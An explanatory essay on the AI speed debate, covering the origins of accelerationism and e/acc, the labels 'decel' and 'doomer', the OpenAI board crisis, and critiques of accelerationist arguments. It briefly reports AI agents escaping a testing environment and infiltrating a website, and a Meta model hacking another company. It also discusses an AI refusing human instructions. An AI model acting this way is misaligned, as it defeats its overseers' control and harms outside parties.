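# Accelerationists and Decelerationists in the AI Debate, and What a Synthesis Would Require

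## The two camps and where their names came from

Many of the people who build, fund, study and regulate artificial intelligence disagree about how fast it should be developed. Accelerationists want to develop it as fast as possible, with few or no special restraints, while decelerationists want to slow development, pause it or ban parts of it. Accelerationists see AI as the high point of human progress. They expect it to advance medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work, so they believe delay would lead to avoidable deaths. Decelerationists think it is hubris for companies to build machines that may surpass their makers before anyone knows how to control them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with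 our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide from the same month.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds humans in essentially all intellectual work. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. This is called "full" when no human takes part. Each round could go faster than the last, so both hopes and fears about AI tend to focus on recursive self-improvement.

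Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The worry behind the word, as described in NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, is how people would keep something smarter than themselves on their side if they built it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that a person's goals, interests and stated preferences can differ, and that one person's wishes conflict with another's, so what people want is itself in dispute. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some scholars of AI's social harms use the phrase more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

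### A critic's word becomes a creed

The British critical theorist Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" in 2010 as a term of criticism. According to the University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times*, a case study of Noys's influence, he was criticizing philosophers of the 1970s who wanted to speed up market forces until capitalism fell into crisis. He had in mind French writers such as Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard. Marx had written that capital is itself the barrier to capitalist production. In a passage that the art journal e-flux quoted, Noys described these writers' reply as "we must crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself". Noys thought this was an exotic form of the old politics of making things worse in the hope that they get better.

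Nick Land, the philosopher most closely tied to the idea, had been developing it since the 1990s without the name. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he explained it through the engineering notion of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any drift and hold the temperature steady. Land argues that capitalism works by positive feedback, with commerce and industry stimulating each other in a runaway process that has no purpose beyond its own growth. Mankind, he writes, is "its temporary host, not its master."

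In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto that claimed accelerationism as a positive programme for the left, in which society would keep accelerating technology but leave capitalism behind. Noys responded with a hostile book the next year. Land rejected the programme from the opposite side, arguing that nobody can separate capitalism from the acceleration of technology. The left-wing version had largely faded by the time of *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025). Violent far-right extremists now use the word for attacks meant to speed up racial conflict, but that usage is unrelated to the dispute over AI. The other usage that lasted was effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

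A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced that movement in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and got puzzled replies, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that had made AI risk one of its main causes. In diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a conversation from March of that year, Beff recalled that the founders "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that".

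*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text from July 2022, credits Land with the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land saw a process without meaning, but the *Notes* describe a direction to follow, the "will of the universe", which supposedly favours civilisations that capture and use ever more energy. This is a considerable leap, since knowing which arrangements of matter tend to spread does not tell anyone which arrangements to want. Still, the *Notes* gave engineers and investors a cheerful version of a bleak philosophy. During 2023 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their public profiles, and Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of that October brought a similar outlook to a much larger audience.

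### "Decel" and "doomer"

The *Notes* already called the other side "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work humans can.) On Twitter the label became "decel", which e/acc supporters used as an insult for almost anyone who favoured restraint, including advocates of lower economic growth. Few people call themselves decels.

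"Doomer" has spread further. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. People define the word differently. *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes first assuming that it meant someone with a p(doom), a personal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, above about 80%, then hearing several other definitions after asking a few questions at a party. In practice, opponents apply the label both to people who think extinction is likely and to people who think it is just plausible enough to justify precautions. The broader sense includes even the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who, as NPR noted, signed a public statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI".

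Most people whom opponents call doomers first described themselves as advocates of "AI safety". Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that they lost that name to groups with concerns smaller than human extinction. Some critics defend "doomer" because the people it describes have not settled on a replacement. The forum writer objects that a label turns a prediction into an identity, which is a better objection than rudeness. People should revise their estimate of the danger when the evidence changes, and that is harder once they and everyone else see them as "doomers", or once they have "e/acc" in their profiles.

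### The OpenAI board crisis

In the spring of 2023, reporters were still describing several groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described a tech industry split into various factions, and ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* found the subgroups "fairly fluid". On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. Commentators offered their own explanations. A day later, Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the firing to a "deep cultural rift" while acknowledging that the full story was unknown. The Economist described a conflict between "doomers" and "boomers", according to Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*, and The Atlantic wrote of a power struggle between "two ideological extremes", as quoted in Goudarzi's *A tale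 of two camps* (2023). Altman was back within days, but the story of two camps persisted and brought e/acc to general notice, as Molly White observed in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

Later evidence fits that story badly. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the decision came from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024. The finding calls for some caution because a committee of OpenAI's own board hired the firm, but testimony in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against the company mostly supports it. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, described a "pattern of behavior" concerning honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. Khaleej Times'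 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Mira Murati, the former technology chief, complaining of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Safety did come up in testimony from another director, Tasha McCauley, who described growing doubts about the board's control of the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, Piedmont Exedra reported. Still, the event that did most to establish the picture of accelerationists fighting decelerationists seems to have been mainly a dispute about honesty and oversight.

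### Why two camps are too few

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center divides the debate into three camps: accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* credits this "AI triad" framing to the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. As defined for the center's November 2025 debate, *AI Triad*, accelerationists see AI as a force for human progress, and safetyists warn of existential risks that outpace our capacity for control. Skeptics distrust talk of both salvation and doomsday, and study how AI amplifies existing social and economic inequalities. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found nearly the same division in manifesto-style texts, with "critical AI scholars" in place of skeptics.

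A skeptic can object that an automated hiring system discriminates against some applicants without taking any view on whether the next frontier model should arrive in six months or six years. It would therefore be a mistake to place the skeptics halfway between fast and slow.

Texas Public Radio draws a finer map, most of which fits into a table.

| Faction | Chief concern | What its members want | Examples |
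|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the "tech right" | Regulation that holds back AI's benefits or lets China overtake the US | Rapid development, free of regulation | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman |
| Populist right | Job losses, the tech industry's political power, child safety, threats to traditional and religious values | Restraints on AI and on the companies behind it | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson |
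| Safetyists | Catastrophe or extinction at the hands of autonomous machines | Safety research and regulation | Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Effective altruists | Existential risk, with special weight on future generations | Funding for safety research and risk reduction | Holden Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| AI ethics | Bias, surveillance, exploitation of workers, environmental costs, concentrated power | Attention to present harms and accountability for them | Timnit Gebru |

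A further group treats AI as a normal technology and rejects the utopian and the dystopian accounts together.

Some of these borders are firmer than others. The one inside the first row is real, because the tech right is nationalist and wants American dominance, whereas e/acc's founding texts are about the universe and hardly mention the United States. The line between safetyists and effective altruists is doubtful. The guide separates them by role, with effective altruists providing the money and safetyists doing the research and public advocacy. Yet it places Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although he co-founded a research institute and has advocated publicly, writing in TIME, as Semafor reported, that the dangers of AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The populist right is the hardest group to fit into a two-camp account, because it splits President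 Trump's political coalition, and his advisers overwhelmingly favour acceleration.

Bristow and colleagues object to sorting people into two camps. They criticize the split between "Ethics" (researchers on present social harms) and "Alignment" (researchers on the control of future AI), which became visible when the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause drew sharp criticism from people who were themselves trying to reduce AI's harms. Their argument also applies to the split between accelerationists and decelerationists. They list issues on which people disagree, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether a global race exists and what follows if it does. Many people hold combinations of answers that match neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues also cite research on political conflict,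 which has found that sorting opinions into exclusive groups makes stereotyping easier and destructive conflict more likely. They argue from published positions and do not measure how strongly the answers correlate, so their essay shows that mixed views exist but not how common they are.

### What the labels run together

The labels "accelerationist" and "decelerationist" each combine answers to at least four questions: how powerful AI will become, how dangerous it is, how fast development should go, and who should decide.

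Committed accelerationists and people who fear extinction largely agree about AI's power, since both expect it to transform the human condition. From the New World's *The AI Trident* calls this pattern a horseshoe, with the two ends bending towards each other. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and trace both camps to a shared set of ideas about transcending human limits, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. Ethan Zuckerman discussed their argument in Prospect shortly after the OpenAI crisis. This shared ancestry isn't evidence that either camp is wrong about the technology, but it helps explain why AI ethicists, who doubt that AI will be so transformative, find the quarrel between the other two so strange.

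Bristow and colleagues identify the likelihood of AI escaping human control as one of the root disagreements, from which disputes about urgency, money and regulation follow. People who agree on that likelihood may still disagree over values. Alignment researchers tend to focus on the welfare of the greatest number, including future generations, while Ethics researchers give priority to those who are already most burdened.

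Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't determine how fast someone wants to build it. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense. Yet Anthropic is one of the companies building the most capable models. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two stories that many of the big players try to believe at once. In one, humanity may lose control of AI and must slow down together; in the other, China is an adversary and America must outrun it alone. The beliefs are compatible, since someone can think AI is very dangerous and even more dangerous in a rival's hands, but no country can follow both policies.

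Framing the debate around speed obscures, above all, the question of who decides. Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both called for restrictions on AI at a Washington conference in September 2026. Texas Public Radio reported that Sanders wanted a treaty with China and an immediate pause until scientists had set safety rules, while Bannon wanted a national regulator and no American AI technology for China. E/acc leaves the decision to markets, arguing that no central authority can understand such a complex system. Land doubts that anyone will get to decide, because "doing anything, at this point, would take too long."

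## The accelerationist case in its own texts

Accelerationists rest their case on five arguments. Technology has been the main source of human welfare, so delaying AI costs lives. Growth in intelligence and energy use follows from the laws of physics, and people should help it along. Past alarms about new technology proved false. A country that slows down lets a rival win. Markets and courts already punish unsafe products, so special restraints are unnecessary. Some accelerationists add that it would be good for AI to succeed humanity, but others reject this outright.

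Few advocates use all of these. Verdon and his pseudonymous co-author bayeslord based *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on physics. Andreessen relied on economics and history, first in "Why AI Will Save the World", which his venture capital firm a16z published in June 2023, and then in his manifesto that October. Sacks, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, have written and spoken mostly about markets, rivals and exaggerated fears. Several of these men profit from the fast-growing AI industry. Andreessen's fund backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, Time reported. Nvidia sells the chips that train AI models, and Meta builds its own models. The men's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they are right, though their texts do show what accelerationists believe and why.

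### Why delay would cost lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because developed countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he says, only technology can keep raising living standards. He believes that intelligence drives technology and that AI is a "universal problem solver", so slowing AI would slow progress everywhere, including in medicine and road safety, where unsolved problems kill people. He concludes that preventing AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". He also expects the public to receive most of the benefit, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create.

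The historical part of this argument is strong. Andreessen's examples include vaccines, electric light and the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, which did improve and save lives on a vast scale. But when he claims that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, he counts only the deaths from delay. If building AI faster also makes a catastrophe more likely, haste can cause deaths too, and the two risks have to be weighed against each other, as economists have since tried to do. Andreessen doesn't weigh them because he thinks the catastrophe is imaginary, so his charge of murder depends on his reasons for dismissing the danger.

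In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked who was actually calling for slower AI in science and medicine. A government could restrict the largest general-purpose models and leave specialised drug-discovery tools alone. Accelerationists can answer that the general-purpose models will make the discoveries. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to help find new drugs. If he is right, limiting general models would slow medicine too. Skeptics reject the premise about AI's power, and Axios reported in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that many of them dismissed Andreessen's hopes as "AI hype".

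The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2026 that materials and politics, not intelligence, limit growth. Some of Andreessen's own examples support this view. He laments that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear power plants that President Nixon called for in 1973, and he blames bad ideas, not a shortage of engineers. In the a16z essay, he complains that housing, education and health care resist new technology because governments intervene in them so heavily.

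If a treatment takes two years to discover and ten to test, approve and manufacture, an AI that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the wait by only a sixth. Accelerationists can reply that AI will speed up the other stages too, or that voters should remove the political obstacles, but the second reply shifts the urgent work from AI companies to regulators and planning offices. The objection weakens the promise of explosive growth more than it weakens the claim that delay does harm, because when the stages follow one another, discovering a treatment a year later still means patients get it a year later.

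### The argument from physics

Verdon and bayeslord try to show that acceleration follows from the way matter behaves. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture that energy and maintain its own structure. The physicist Jeremy England's name for this is dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy spread out until it can do no more work).
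3. Life, intelligence, companies and capitalism are successive forms of the same process, each better at finding energy and using it.
4. Nobody can steer so complex a process from the top, and attempts to do so suppress the variety on which adaptation depends.
5. People should therefore speed the process up.

The second step claims more than the physics supports. Verdon and bayeslord cite results associated with the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Crooks compared the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of the same process running backwards, and found that

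P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to undo itself, and the odds against reversal grow exponentially. That explains why smoke does not turn back into wood. It does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, and it gives no special place to civilisations. The Sun produces entropy on an enormous scale with no intelligence at all.

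Even perfect physics wouldn't support the last step, as a reader showed in a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In the reader's story, a doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, some e/acc supporters answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. The contributor found this defeatist for a movement that presents itself as bold. It also undercuts the movement's purpose, because if nobody can stop the process, it needs no help from accelerationists and decelerationists are harmless. Yet Verdon and bayeslord evidently fear that regulators can slow the process by decades, in which case resisting it isn't futile.

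The fourth step is more persuasive and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Verdon and bayeslord draw on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which they paraphrase as saying that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. By analogy, an economy that tries many things has more successes to copy. Planners have incomplete information and simplified models, and a mistake at the top of a hierarchy affects everyone below. Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion through the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among buyers and sellers and that no central office can collect it.

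This is a good argument for letting many companies experiment with products that can fail one at a time. Selection improves a population by eliminating failures, so it works only if the rest of the population survives those failures, which people who fear extinction doubt. "Fitness" also measures how well something spreads rather than whether it benefits anyone, so an addictive app can be fitter than a useful one.

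Andreessen also wants intelligence and energy to grow together without limit. He would raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. But he wants the energy for people, to make goods almost free and support a population of 50 billion or more. The objection about drawing values from physics does not apply to him, because he starts by valuing human abundance.

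### The record of false alarms

In the a16z essay, Andreessen writes that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic. He argues that the fears proved exaggerated every time, so people should expect the same of the fears about AI. Zuckerberg makes the point more gently, writing that each great advance made people afraid of being left behind, but more of them ended up healthier, freer and more prosperous each time. In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The same month, Huang put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) notes that only weeks earlier he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

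The historical record is most useful on jobs. Andreessen argues that machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire people to supply them. He says that people who predict mass unemployment wrongly assume a fixed amount of work to be shared between humans and machines. After panics about outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, the world had more jobs at higher wages in late 2019 than ever before.

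This pattern depends on there being work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines. Andreessen appeals to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. Under this principle, the less productive partner can still have a role in trade, but that role may not pay enough to live on. If a company can copy an AI worker cheaply, it won't pay a human more than the copy costs to do the same job. Andreessen replies that replacing all human labour would push prices almost to zero and produce a material utopia. That might make wages unimportant if people without them still had some claim on the output.

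The historical record is much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a warning of human extinction that came true. If a hundred civilisations each developed ten technologies, and each technology had a 10% chance of destroying its inventors, about 35 civilisations would survive. Historians in all 35 could truthfully report that every warning of extinction had been false. Accelerationists can reasonably reply that such dangerous technologies would probably also have caused many disasters short of extinction, which survivors could count, so this selection effect weakens the evidence from history but doesn't cancel it. Some dangers also stayed small because people acted on the warnings. Fire can burn down entire cities, as Andreessen himself notes, which is why cities have building codes and fire brigades.

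Andreessen concedes that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about, so he needs a separate reason to think AI won't turn on people. He says that expecting it to do so is a "category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

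Whether AI is alive matters less than he assumes. A chess program has no wants in the human sense, but it reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and infiltrated a website, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's optimistic essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. These incidents are far from extinction, but they involved AI systems doing things that toasters have not done.

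Andreessen also asks what would falsify the claim that AI might kill everyone, and how people would know they were getting close to the danger. Decelerationists should answer him, but he and Huang should answer the same questions about their own views, since neither calling the idea a "category error" nor putting its probability at zero leaves much room for warning signs. Sacks has taken a more defensible position, which he could revise if the evidence changed. In May 2025 he called loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about" but said that others had hyped them far beyond the evidence, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

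### If one country slows, a rival wins

Andreessen considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that model abroad, and that the country that leads in AI will shape the world. He therefore wants the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and outcompete China, as Ronald Reagan outcompeted the Soviet Union. This argument also depends on the premise that China would not slow down if America did. Sacks made that claim in September 2026, saying, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Huang, by contrast, told CBS that America should move as fast as it can irrespective of anybody else, Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reported.

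This is a serious argument against a pause by the United States alone, but it has less force against a pause that both countries observe and can verify. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. He may be right, but negotiators could test that forecast. The argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, because coming first is no advantage otherwise.

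Andreessen also argues that no government could ban AI. He compares it to air and calls it the easiest material in the world to come by, since anyone can learn to build it from free courses and open-source code. He imagines "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" seizing computer chips. But if AI spreads like air, no country can keep a lead in it for long. If a lead depends on scarce chips and enormous data centres, a country could keep one, but governments could also regulate AI, because they can find a data centre without searching every home. Andreessen could plausibly reply that old models spread freely while the newest ones require great resources. But then his argument against controlling AI does not apply to frontier models, the ones that most advocates of a slowdown want to restrain.

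### Markets and liability as safeguards

Zuckerberg answered calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying that companies already have good reasons to make AI safe. He argued that nobody will want an agent that ignores instructions, so "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He gave the example of Meta's Muse system, which the company had delayed for several months to work on safety and security. He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products for people rather than to recursive self-improvement (Business Standard, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Huang made the same argument in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, saying that a company that doubts its product should hold it back and that "We don't need any new laws."

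Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, also warned OpenAI and Anthropic that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. In the same post, quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he wrote that they should simply slow down if they thought their unreleased models were too dangerous.

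Companies do have these incentives. Customers pay for reliability, and by Zuckerberg's account, the Muse delay shows a company responding to that. But customers punish failures that hurt them. An agent that helps its user break into a hospital's computers is well aligned with that user, and the hospital doesn't choose which model the user buys. Courts can make companies pay for harm to outsiders, but only after the damage is done and only up to what the company owns. The threat of a lawsuit deters too little when a catastrophe could bankrupt the company that caused it or leave no working courts.

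Huang's rule about releases also does not cover the harm an AI company can cause before a model reaches the market, while developing it or using it internally. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before there was a product for customers to reject.

Liability also depends on law, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no new laws are necessary. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm that a defective product causes even if nobody proves negligence. The European Union will apply this standard to standalone software from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*), but legislators had to write it into law first. Anyone who wants liability to replace regulation has to say who pays, for which harms, and what a victim must prove.

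Andreessen accepts deliberate misuse as a real risk and relies on criminal law and defensive AI to address it. Hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, he writes, and defenders can use the same AI as attackers. Zuckerberg illustrates the second idea with lawyers. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, the courts would become unfair, but if everyone had one, they would be fairer than they are today. The comparison works where both sides face similar tasks, but less well for disease, because an attacker needs to release only one dangerous virus while defenders have to make and distribute a vaccine for millions of people. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this. According to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*, he wants tighter regulation of the physical production of harmful materials. He also proposes that labs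 share partly trained versions of their models with the government so that officials can strengthen critical infrastructure in advance.

### Do safety rules serve the incumbents?

Regulatory capture happens when the companies that a regulator oversees bend its rules to their advantage. Andreessen explains it through the "Baptists and Bootleggers" of American Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. He sees sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists. He sees the bootleggers as the companies that would gain from a barrier to competition and the experts who earn their living by warning of danger. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to restrain the big banks but which left them bigger.

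In October 2025 Sacks applied this charge to Anthropic, accusing it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting startups. By August 2026 he was attacking a proposed federal body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted that it would slow the industry, hand victory to China and end in regulatory capture.

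The mechanism is plausible, because testing and paperwork cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one and so are a bigger burden for the small one. Large companies can also send experts to help write the rules. The Dodd-Frank example is weaker than Andreessen suggests, since the growth of the big banks after the law doesn't show that the law caused it.

A motive also doesn't show that capture is taking place. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company was closely aligned with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, described how Dario Amodei also rejected the charge and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. Suspicion about financial motives can't settle who is right, because it applies to everyone with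 money in the industry. Anthropic might profit from rules that burden its competitors, and Andreessen, Huang and Zuckerberg might equally profit from having no rules.

How a safety rule affects competition depends on the rule. A requirement that applies only to companies training the most expensive models spares most startups, but a licence for every new model would hit them hard, and Sacks's complaint about queues is strongest against that kind of rule. Liability, his preferred alternative, also somewhat favours large companies, because they can more easily afford insurance and lawyers. Andreessen himself accepts that the Baptists are sometimes right about the danger even though they serve as cover for the bootleggers. The capture argument is therefore a reason to design safety rules carefully, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

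Sacks wrote that if the two leading labs did not want superintelligence to exist, they could just agree not to make it. According to Constantin, he told them to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". His suspicion has some basis, because an agreement among competitors to slow down is also an agreement to compete less. But a lab that slows down alone faces the same problem that Sacks describes between countries. Its rivals carry on, and it loses its place at the frontier with little effect on the danger. Sacks cannot consistently treat this problem as decisive when the rival is China and as an excuse when the rival is another American company.

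Zuckerberg worries that restrictions would concentrate power, whoever designs them. In an op-ed quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". If superintelligence is coming regardless, restrictions mostly decide who gets to use it, and he trusts no small group with that much power. Sacks's advice to the labs assumes instead that they could choose not to build it. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits or fund public research. Even if many people reached superintelligence through Meta's services, they would still depend on Meta.

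### Successors to humanity

Verdon and bayeslord have no particular loyalty to biological life. They write that most of the universe's free energy lies far from Earth, and that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach it. They compare the belief that the future must belong to humans with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Humans would never have existed, they argue, if every species among our ancestors had feared its own offshoots. They also don't worry that unconscious machines might inherit everything, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete "zombie" ones.

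The comparison with evolution is made from the descendants' point of view. Humans can be glad that their ancestors gave way to them, but the ancestors gained nothing from it, and this time humans would be the ones giving way. The argument depends even more on the claim about zombies, because if that claim is false, the successors might fill the galaxy with activity that nobody experiences. Verdon and bayeslord support it only by assuming that consciousness appears once intelligence grows large enough. Natural selection favours whatever works, and nobody knows whether a machine has to be conscious to be extremely capable.

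The claim that e/acc supporters want AI to kill everyone is unfair. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it a smear and reports that Verdon doesn't expect that outcome, since a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets will keep AI aligned with human interests. But believing that more consciousness is better does not by itself protect humans if machines could supply more of it.

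Other accelerationists do not want humanity to have successors. Andreessen names both Beff Jezos and Nick Land among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, yet he insists that the machine formed by technology and markets "works for us" and that people will always be its masters. Zuckerberg's programme aims to give individuals more power. Sacks is the most alarmed of the three. In remarks that Freedom Bunker quoted, he said his biggest worry was that a company would train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, with moral status and the freedom to refuse human instructions. He called this a "recipe for Frankenstein", a story Andreessen had used as an example of irrational fear. Sacks blames the training rather than the technology, but his worry makes sense only if an AI could come to reject its makers' commands, which many decelerationists also fear.

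## The decelerationist case in its own texts

The fear that machines might escape their makers' control is older than the AI industry. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He pointed to programs that learned checkers by studying past games and adjusting the weight they gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

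Wiener worried that a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so they may criticize it only after the damage is done. He also worried that it may carry out a request in a way nobody wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener thought that a machine trained on war games could make the same kind of mistake, winning on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. If people can't intervene once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Either problem would be manageable alone, because people could correct a slow machine with the wrong purpose and wouldn't need to correct a fast one with the right purpose.

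Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, but he did not ask anyone to stop developing them. He called it naive to assume that rushing to use new powers is always better. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger of computers getting the upper hand came mainly from "intellectual laziness" about what they can and can't do.

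Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further and argued for giving up some technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could build them with knowledge alone. He wrote that his grandmother, a nurse for almost 70 years, would probably have thought it "greatly arrogant" to design a robotic replacement species while people still struggle to make simple things work. Joy agreed. He had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable and thought that people tend to overestimate their design abilities.

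A charge of hubris is weak by itself, since critics could have made it against heart surgery or the Moon landing. Joy's version is stronger because he based it on how often his own field's products fail. But he also thought a breakthrough to self-copying nanomachines was quite likely within 20 years. It hasn't come, so accelerationists can fairly count that forecast as another false alarm. His guess that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 looks more plausible now than it did when he made it.

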